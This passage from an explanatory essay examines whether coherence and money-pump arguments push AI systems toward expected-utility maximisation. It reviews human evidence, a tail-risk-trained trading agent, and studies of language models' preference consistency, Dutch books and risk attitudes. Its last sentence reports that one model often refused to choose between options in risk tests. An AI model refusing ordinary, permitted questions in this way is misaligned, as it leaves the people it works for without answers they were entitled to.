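The weaker premise that Bales thinks survives is that AI systems will tend to move closer to immunity, above all in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, reaches a similar position. Grace describes a "coherence force" that changes a system only if four conditions hold:

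- The system can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make fixing it a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates the system to become coherent.
- The system can alter its own preferences.

Someone with power over the system, such as its developer, could meet these conditions on its behalf. Grace thinks the force exists but may often be too weak to matter. Her examples of waste suggest that the force doesn't always need an exploiter. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different aims will spend much of its effort undoing its own work, even if no outsider profits. But this waste comes from conflicting aims, and a system with Allais-type preferences can have a single stable ranking of everything it might get.

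Besides expecting exploitation to push AI systems toward coherence, Omohundro assumed that they will want to restate their goals as a utility function. *AI prediction case study 5* identifies this as a key assumption. Omohundro offered people's desire to improve themselves as evidence for his model, but many people have no such desire, which is evidence against it.

Exploitation probably puts less pressure on AI systems to satisfy independence than to satisfy transitivity. Circular preferences allow what *Money pumping* calls strong pumps, which can restart immediately and could empty a system's account in minutes. Violations of independence allow only weak pumps, which need a new lottery each time.

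### What the human evidence suggests about the pressure

The evidence on people tests the second premise. An agent is under pressure to become coherent only if someone exploits it, the loss is large enough to matter, and the feedback affects the preference itself.

- In the laboratory pumps, people who lost money quickly became more consistent, but the pumps exploited preference reversals and people mostly responded by correcting their prices.
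- When researchers point out a violation of independence, people revise their choices to fit the axiom only about a third of the time.
- In experiments with staged risks, many people abandon their plans, but no trader was there to charge them for it.
- Insurance customers overpay, but insurers would earn less by buying the policies back, so they have no reason to complete a pump.
- Heavy lottery players lose hundreds of dollars a year through unfavourable prices, which they can go on paying out of their wages.
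- Professional traders made Allais's choices less often than students did, but the prizes were tiny, and trading may attract such people rather than train them.
- In models of market selection, some people who violate expected utility survive and some who satisfy it disappear.

Only the laboratory pumps came close to meeting all three conditions, and even there the feedback mostly changed people's prices, not their attitudes to risk. Elsewhere, there is usually no exploiter. So the second premise looks false as a general rule for people, though it may hold for errors that visibly and often cost them money.

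### What the conclusion would predict

Bales also objects that, even if both premises were true, learning that a system acts as an expected-utility maximiser would tell us nothing unless we also knew something about its utility function. Suppose someone pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. Her preferences seem circular, but she is maximising utility if she values a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot most at two and an apple most at three.

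Allais's two choices can also be made consistent by adding a separate utility for certainty, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed. On this view, people who pay the pennies are buying a feeling, so they aren't being exploited. In the Arbital essay, Yudkowsky accepts that people may value such feelings, but doubts that a minute of reassurance should outweigh millions of dollars.

The argument therefore needs a limit on what counts as an outcome. If only the money counts, the conclusion is a real prediction that capable systems will not make Allais's choices. Supporters then have to defend that prediction with the two premises, and can't redescribe the outcomes later to save it.

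### How AI systems differ from people

The pressure on AI systems is stronger for several reasons. The trader with the card and the wheel has to guess which gambles his customer prefers and how much she will pay, but he can ask an AI system directly. If the system answers consistently, ten questions are enough to find the highest fee it will accept between $0 and $1,000, to the nearest dollar, because each answer halves the range. He can also start a fresh copy for every question, so that no copy has a record of earlier questions that would reveal the test. And he can have another program search thousands of gambles for a violation.

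An exploiter who finds a violation in one copy of an AI system can use it against every copy. A naive customer loses $45 on average in the card-and-wheel scheme, so a million naive copies, each with its own ticket, would lose about $45 million, and their owner would certainly notice. People seldom get feedback that changes their preferences, and no insurer's customer can be retrained, but the owner could add the scheme to the system's training and penalise the losing trades directly. That could change the system's behaviour within days.

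The pressure towards coherence is also weaker because developers train AI systems to succeed at tasks, and a system that writes good software earns the same reward whatever it would choose between two lotteries. If few tasks involve staged gambles, training would do little to remove an Allais-type preference. A system that learns from human writing and judgements may even acquire such preferences.

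Developers who discover a money pump can also stop the losses without changing the preference that allows them, so the system would still not maximise expected utility. They might cap the system's spending, require a person to approve its trades, or train it to refuse any offer that would reverse an earlier trade.

The most important difference may be that an AI system can commit itself more easily than a person can. A resolute person has to turn down money she wants when it is offered. Training can settle in advance what a system will do in each situation, so the system need not be tempted later.

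### An agent trained on its worst results

Reinforcement learning shows how this could work. A program tries actions, receives a score, and gradually adjusts its *policy*, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. The usual score is the average total reward, which makes the program maximise an expected value. Developers who worry about rare disasters can use a tail-risk objective instead. A common one is *conditional value at risk*, the average result in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%.

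Suppose developers train a trading program on a score that gives equal weight to its average result and to the average of its worst 10% of results. The table applies this score to the common ratio choices.

| Option | Average | Average of worst 10% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | $3,000 | $3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,200 | $0 | 1,600 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $750 | $0 | 375 |
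| 20% chance of $4,000 | $800 | $0 | 400 |

The program takes the certain $3,000 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. Its preferences are complete and transitive, but they violate independence in the same direction that people's preferences usually do.

Suppose the program now encounters the trader with the card and the wheel during training. The tickets and the $20 and $100 fees are unchanged. Each complete run, from the first offer to the final payout, counts as one result.

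| Policy | Average | Average of worst 10% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every trade | $750 | $0 | 375 |
| Buy the new ticket and keep it | $780 | −$20 | 380 |
| Make both trades | $705 | −$20 | 342.5 |

The best policy is to buy the new ticket and keep it, as a resolute chooser would. Making both trades scores worst. Any score that ranks a policy higher when it pays more in every outcome will penalise a sure loss, so training on such a score removes the money pump but leaves the preference for certainty in place.

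This policy depends on commitment. If the program recalculated its score from scratch after a heart, it would pay the $100. The certain sum, less both fees, would score 2,880, while keeping the ticket would average $3,180 with a worst tenth of −$20, and so score only 1,580. If the program instead calculates its score from the start, it keeps the ticket. No heart appears in 75% of runs, and those runs already fill the worst 10%. A wheel that fails after a heart leaves the program with the same −$20, so it can't make the worst tenth any worse. The decision therefore affects only the average, which is higher with the wheel.

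The mathematics shows what the program has to commit to. If X is the final result and α is the share of cases that count as the worst, then

conditional value at risk = the largest value, over all b, of b − E[max(b − X, 0)] / α

where E means the average and b acts as a threshold below which results count as bad. For any fixed b, this is the average of an ordinary utility function that falls steeply below b. The best threshold for the winning policy is −$20. If the program keeps that threshold after a heart, holding the ticket scores 1,580 and swapping it scores 1,430, so it holds. If it chooses a new threshold, the best one for the certain sum is $2,880, and it swaps. Within a single run, then, the committed program acts exactly like an expected-utility maximiser. Across different starting positions it doesn't, because each start has its own threshold.

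The formula also prevents anyone from pumping the program if it starts with a sure sum. For a fixed threshold, the score of a mixture of two lotteries is the average of their scores. Letting each lottery have its own best threshold can only raise the separate scores, so the program never prefers a mixture to both of its parts. Its preferences are therefore quasiconvex, which by Green's result is enough to rule out such a pump.

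The protection can fail when the program starts with a lottery. After a heart is drawn, the program needs a record of the draw to distinguish the trader's second offer from a fresh choice between $3,000 and the wheel, where it should take the money. If developers let it replan at every step with the same score, it becomes a naive chooser and pays both fees. If the second offer never came up in training, the program has learned no response to it and may treat it as a fresh choice.

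Developers could repair these failures by giving the program a better memory or a wider range of training examples. They could also replace the score with the plain average, which would make the program an expected-value maximiser. But it would then choose the wheel over a certain $3,000 in a fresh choice, which scores 1,600 instead of 3,000 on the original measure. As long as developers want to avoid bad worst-case results, training will push the program away from expected value in that choice, even as it teaches the program to turn the trader down.

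## What tests of AI systems show

Newer and larger language models make more consistent choices than older and smaller ones on several measures, but the improvement is uneven. Little of the evidence bears directly on Allais-type preferences, because researchers have mostly tested other kinds of consistency. The table separates four properties that people often treat as one.

| Property | Example of a violation | How a trader could profit |
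|---|---|---|
| Independence | Taking a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000 | Sell a lottery in stages and charge for a swap in between |
| Transitivity | Choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A | Charge for each swap and start again |
| Fit to one utility function | Valuing two hotel rooms $120 apart when pricing them separately and $155 apart when comparing them | Buy, swap and sell at the conflicting values |
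| Coherent probabilities | Giving rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance | Place bets that together can't lose |

Someone with Allais-type preferences violates independence but can have the other three properties. So a model that passes tests of those three may still make the choices Allais described.

### Are larger models' preferences less circular?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, then picked random sets of three outcomes and checked whether the choices were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered at random would make circular choices a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular.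 The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

They also tested whether a single utility function could account for each model's choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies from answer to answer around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If two averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the language model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

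Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, gave similar preferences a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checking that the steps were in a sensible order, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A consistent model should choose the ladder statement at least as often at each step as at the weaker step before it. The table shows how often this held across all seven steps.

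| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |

The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini, with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, training a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model more consistent. Reasoning before answering helped the GPT models a lot but made GLM-4.5 worse.

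When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. So a model could prefer the improved statement to the original, the original to some other statement, and that other statement to the improved one. A trader could charge for each swap in this cycle if he could trade the outcomes.

These results and Mazeika and colleagues' can both be right, despite seeming to conflict, if larger models rank outcomes well overall but still make mistakes between close neighbours. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 will usually be far apart in a model's ranking, so small inconsistencies won't produce a circle. They do show up on a ladder, where the steps are close together. The ladder test is also strict, because one fall in six steps is enough to fail it. If each step went the right way 92% of the time, independently of the others, only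 61% of ladders would pass, which is close to the average of 59.5% across all 16 versions of the models tested. The finding that consistency doesn't rise with size also depends mainly on three models from one family, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compared many models over a much wider range.

Another weakness of the ladder scores is that a model passes if it gives the same answer at every step, because its results never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score, but its answers changed little from step to step, and it showed a statistically clear upward trend less often than any other model. Turning on reasoning also made clear trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models. Part of their improvement may therefore come from ignoring the differences between steps rather than ranking the steps correctly.

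### Prices that contradict each other

A model can avoid circular choices and still value things inconsistently. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change before the person was indifferent between them.

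Suppose a model's answers put the most the person would pay at $500 for room A and $620 for room B. If the listed prices are $400 and $540, A offers $100 of surplus value and B offers $80, so B would have to be $20 cheaper to match A. If the model's answer is instead that B could cost $15 more, that implies B is worth $155 more than A, not $120 more. An agent that acted on all these answers, and would sell at the same values, could buy A for $500, pay $155 to swap it for B, and sell B for $620, losing $35. This is the same round of trades that Lichtenstein described to her student.

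Ford and colleagues looked for the set of dollar values that best fitted each model's answers. For five of the six models, they could rule out a single consistent set in all nine groups of questions, and for the sixth in four of the nine. The typical remaining error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19–45% for hotels. In 2–13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the separate prices and the direct comparison clearly favoured different offers. This resembles human preference reversals, but the choices involve no risk, so they can't violate independence. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person however much she has already spent, which is a less safe assumption for an apartment than for a flight.

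*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), a study of mostly small open models, found an even simpler inconsistency. People usually demand more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it. The models did the opposite with everyday objects such as mugs and notebooks. If a model would sell a mug for $8 and buy one for $10, a trader could buy its mug for $8, sell it back for $10, and repeat until the model ran out of money. The prices were hypothetical answers to separate questions, though, and a model that could see its earlier trades might refuse to continue.

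### Do models satisfy independence?

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility that models assigned to lotteries with the lotteries' expected utility. The average gap was smaller for more capable models. The result was similar when models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the outcome of an election.

A small average gap is encouraging but doesn't rule out Allais's choices, which can depend on tiny differences. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, someone who values $5 million at 1.2 times as much as $1 million makes both of Allais's choices, even though the expected utilities of the two options in each choice differ by only 1% of the value of $1 million. A model could make errors of that size at probabilities near 1 and still have a very small average gap.

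Tak and colleagues tested whether models satisfy the axioms of independence, completeness, transitivity and continuity. Models satisfied them more often when they reasoned before answering. The independence result is little evidence about Allais-type preferences, because the instructions told the models to maximise their monetary gain. In the paper's example, both options pay $10 with a 33% chance, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20. The $30 option is plainly better, and someone with rank-dependent preferences would choose it too. Failing this test therefore shows confusion, and a model that passes could still make Allais's choices.

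Choices between sure sums and gambles are better evidence, because Tak and colleagues did not tell the models what to aim for. They used these choices to estimate probability weights for Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. With reasoning turned on, its weights were close to the stated probabilities. If it applied such weights to Allais's problem, it would not make the pair of choices he described.

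The model's probability weights were easy to change. When instructed to act as if it were afraid, the model almost never gambled and gave low weights even to high probabilities. A weighting curve of that shape can produce Allais's original pattern. A trader who can add text to a model's instructions may therefore be able to induce Allais-type preferences instead of looking for a customer who already has them.

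Most of the models also strongly preferred betting on an urn with known odds to betting on one with an unknown mix, the kind of preference that Elga and Gustafsson's pump exploits. But the researchers offered prizes only for drawing red, so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would make the same choice if it expected the unknown urn to contain fewer red balls.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that adding a worse third option to a menu should not change how someone compares the other two. Despite the similar name, it is different from the independence axiom. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested it on 12 models, which chose without reasoning between investments described by the average and standard deviation of their returns. For seven of the models, the researchers could measure how strongly the model preferred an option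 by reading its *logits*, the internal scores that determine how likely each answer is.

The models always favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their choices were rarely circular, with transitivity scores from 0.86 to 1. But adding a clearly inferior third investment often changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster scored the stability of this preference from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds of choosing one over the other stayed the same and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. Average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models. The order of the models' preferences was more stable than their strength, so a trader could exploit this mainly when a model was nearly indifferent between the two.

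None of these models had to weigh stated probabilities, so the results don't show whether they satisfy the independence axiom. Buchanan and Foster assumed a form of expected utility and used it to measure each model's dislike of risk. All 12 were risk averse, to different degrees.

#### Newer models calculate expected values

Some newer models are close to risk neutral. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They measured the sure amount at which each model switched away from the gamble. A risk-neutral model's measured switch point is about 9.5, because it gambles when the sure amount is 9 and is indifferent at 10. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.6, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. Someone who followed Tversky and Kahneman's curves would switch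 at about 7.5.

Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are more likely to calculate the expected values and choose the option with the higher one. Earlier models came closer to risk neutrality when they could see all the sure amounts together or write out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. Calculating expected values would also explain why the newer models' answers depend less on wording, since rewording a question doesn't change those values.

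A model that always did this would satisfy independence. It would buy the new ticket and keep it, so the trader with the card and the wheel would lose money by dealing with the model.

But the evidence doesn't show that models always do this. The benchmark used only even chances, so it doesn't show how models treat a 1% chance or a near certainty. In a test of larger stakes, four of the six models became more cautious as the sums grew. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral with gambles worth $10 on average, but with gambles worth $10 million it accepted a certain payment about 8% below the average. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 10% below the average at the lowest stakes and 24% below at the highest. An expected-utility maximiser could also grow more cautious in this way, so the pattern doesn't by itself violate expected utility theory. But Allais's prizes are in the millions, where these models depart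 most from expected value.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is also an exception to the trend towards stable answers. Its switching point moved by up to 1.5 tokens when the researchers changed details that shouldn't matter, such as whether they presented the sure amounts together or separately. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 never moved by more than 0.2 tokens. If Opus 5 acted on such answers, a trader could sell it the gamble in one format and buy it back for less in another.

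Some of Opus 5's caution has a reason. When choosing investments for a teachers' pension fund, it calculated that the riskier fund had a higher average return but chose the safer one, on the grounds that a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. This is compatible with expected utility, because the outcomes include the effects on retired teachers as well as the returns given in the question. Such choices make a model harder to predict but not exploitable.

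A direct test would give recent models Allais's two choices, or the common ratio pair, without telling them what to maximise. The researcher would also have to disguise the questions, since the originals are in many textbooks and a model may reproduce the expected answer from its training data.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated how much a bettor could be sure to win from 15 models if the models took bets at their stated probabilities. Their calculation relies on the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if it allows no Dutch book.

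Andrews and Sarkar gave the models a stock's daily returns over the past 60 trading days, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. The ranges came from dividing all possible returns at −1, 0 and 1, which gives four basic outcomes and 14 events. They asked each question in a separate session so that a model couldn't check its answers against each other.

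In one case, a model gave a 40% chance to a return between −1 and 0, a 38.33% chance to one between 0 and 1, and an 81.67% chance to one between −1 and 1. The two smaller ranges make up the larger one, but their probabilities add up to only 78.33%. So the bettor buys a $100 ticket on each of the smaller ranges and sells a $100 ticket on the larger one.

| Bet | Return between −1 and 0 | Return between 0 and 1 | Any other return |
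|---|---|---|---|
| Buys −1 to 0 for $40.00 | +$60.00 | −$40.00 | −$40.00 |
| Buys 0 to 1 for $38.33 | −$38.33 | +$61.67 | −$38.33 |
| Sells −1 to 1 for $81.67 | −$18.33 | −$18.33 | +$81.67 |
| Total | +$3.34 | +$3.34 | +$3.34 |

The tickets have a total face value of $300, so the guaranteed profit is about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

With 14 events, it is hard to find the best set of bets by hand, but a computer can do it exactly with a *linear program*, a method for finding the largest value of a quantity under constraints that are all straight-line formulas. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let bᵢ be the stake on it, which is negative if the bettor sells the ticket. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. The program looks for the stakes that give the largest t such that

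Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The left side of the first condition is the bettor's profit in outcome j, so t is his guaranteed profit. The second condition limits his total stake to one dollar, because otherwise he could increase any profit without limit by betting more.

If the probabilities are coherent, t is zero. Otherwise, t is also the size of the smallest correction that would make them coherent, measured by the largest change to any one probability. In the example, adding 1.11 percentage points to the probability of each smaller range and subtracting 1.11 from that of the larger one removes the profit.

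#### How much the bettor could win

The most coherent model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with an average guaranteed profit of 21 cents per $100 staked. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at almost $20. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, where zero is perfect. But the more coherent models were usually more accurate too, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

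Better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate. Coherence can also improve accuracy directly, as Andrews and Sarkar note in discussing earlier work by Daniel Paleka and colleagues. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to no rain. Her average squared error is 0.26 whether or not it rains. If she lowers both forecasts to 50%, it is 0.25. But a coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate, like one who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

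Irrelevant remarks increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The remarks with the biggest effects were that the user claimed to know little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%, and that the user felt optimistic about the stock. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70%, also had a measurable effect. A number like 70% could cause incoherence by pulling every answer towards it. If it raises both the stated chance that an event will happen and the stated chance that it won't, the two will add up to more than 100%.

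Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but naming the company made it less coherent, and adding a news headline made it much less so. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also gave the bettor more to exploit.

Most of this incoherence was systematic. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer to 95% of questions in all five repetitions, so averaging its answers reduced the incoherence only a little. An exploiter could predict such regular errors and plan around them.

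However, when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to the model at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. A bettor would therefore have to collect the model's prices in separate sessions and hold it to them. Nobody placed any of these bets, so the profits measure how incoherent the prices were rather than actual losses. A model given all of them together might well detect the guaranteed loss and refuse the bets.

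### Must language models stay exploitable?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way language models work makes them exploitable. A language model calculates which words are likely to come next. When someone asks it to choose an action, its answer reflects how likely the description of that action is to follow the question, rather than how valuable the action is. Goldstein concludes that such a system's forecasts are bound to be incoherent and its choices intransitive, so Dutch books and money pumps against it will always exist.

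The tests neither confirm nor refute Goldstein's claim. Several of Buchanan and Foster's models had perfect transitivity scores, but the tests covered a limited set of investments, and Goldstein's claim is about everything a model might face. In practice, it matters more how much money the remaining faults would cost. An argument that some inconsistency must exist doesn't establish whether it would cost $20 in every $100 or a fraction of a cent, or whether anyone could find it.

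A model can also write out a calculation before answering, which makes it likely to give the calculated result. Developers can add checks outside the model too. In 2025, Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper proposed repairs for Dutch books and related weaknesses. A simple repair also follows from Andrews and Sarkar's results. A program could ask the model related questions together, or adjust its answers to the nearest coherent set before anyone can bet on them. The model itself would be no more coherent, but a bettor would have nothing to exploit.

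### Training coherence into a model

Developers can also change the model. Buchanan and Foster trained the smaller Llama 3.1 model to have a particular attitude to risk. They described that attitude with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is an investment's average return in percent, σ is its standard deviation, and β measures dislike of risk. Before training, the model's β was about 0.009. It would therefore choose a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% (V = 3.9) over a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30% (V = 1.0). The researchers trained it towards a β of 0.0045 and, separately, towards one of 0.0001. Either value reverses this choice. The trained models' choices closely matched the targets.

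So developers can train a model to have a preference that fits expected utility without anyone exploiting the model first. But the training covered only choices between investments described by a return and a standard deviation. Buchanan and Foster point out that a model's risk preferences in this setting, like a person's, need not describe its behaviour elsewhere. A model with the right β for investments might still make Allais's choices when given probabilities and prizes.

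Isaiah Andrews has proposed a more general method, in which developers penalise a model during training when its answers violate the conditions of theorems like de Finetti's. Developers can apply this penalty without knowing the correct answers. For example, they can't yet check a model's forecasts of stock returns ten years from now, but they can check immediately whether those forecasts are coherent. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the profit calculated by their linear program as the training signal, because it is exact and covers a whole set of answers at once.

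Developers would have to combine the penalty with a reward for accuracy, because otherwise a model could avoid it by giving the same coherent but useless forecast every time. The penalty would also improve only the property it measures, so a penalty on Dutch books would not remove Allais-type preferences. A developer who wanted to remove those would need a separate penalty on violations of independence.

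Developers can train a model to be coherent, or exploitation can weed out its incoherent preferences. The resulting models may look alike, but exploitation removes only the faults that someone finds and profits from. Developers can also remove faults that nobody has exploited, or deliberately keep an exploitable preference and protect the model in some other way.

The trend towards risk neutrality fits neither description exactly. If Mikaelson and colleagues are right, newer models behave more like expected-value maximisers because they are better at arithmetic and more inclined to use it. The coherence argument predicts the same behaviour, but as a result of pressure from exploiters, and nobody in these studies took money from a model. The Claude models also show that the trend isn't inevitable. Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and its successor, Opus 5.5, was even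 more risk-averse and often refused to choose.
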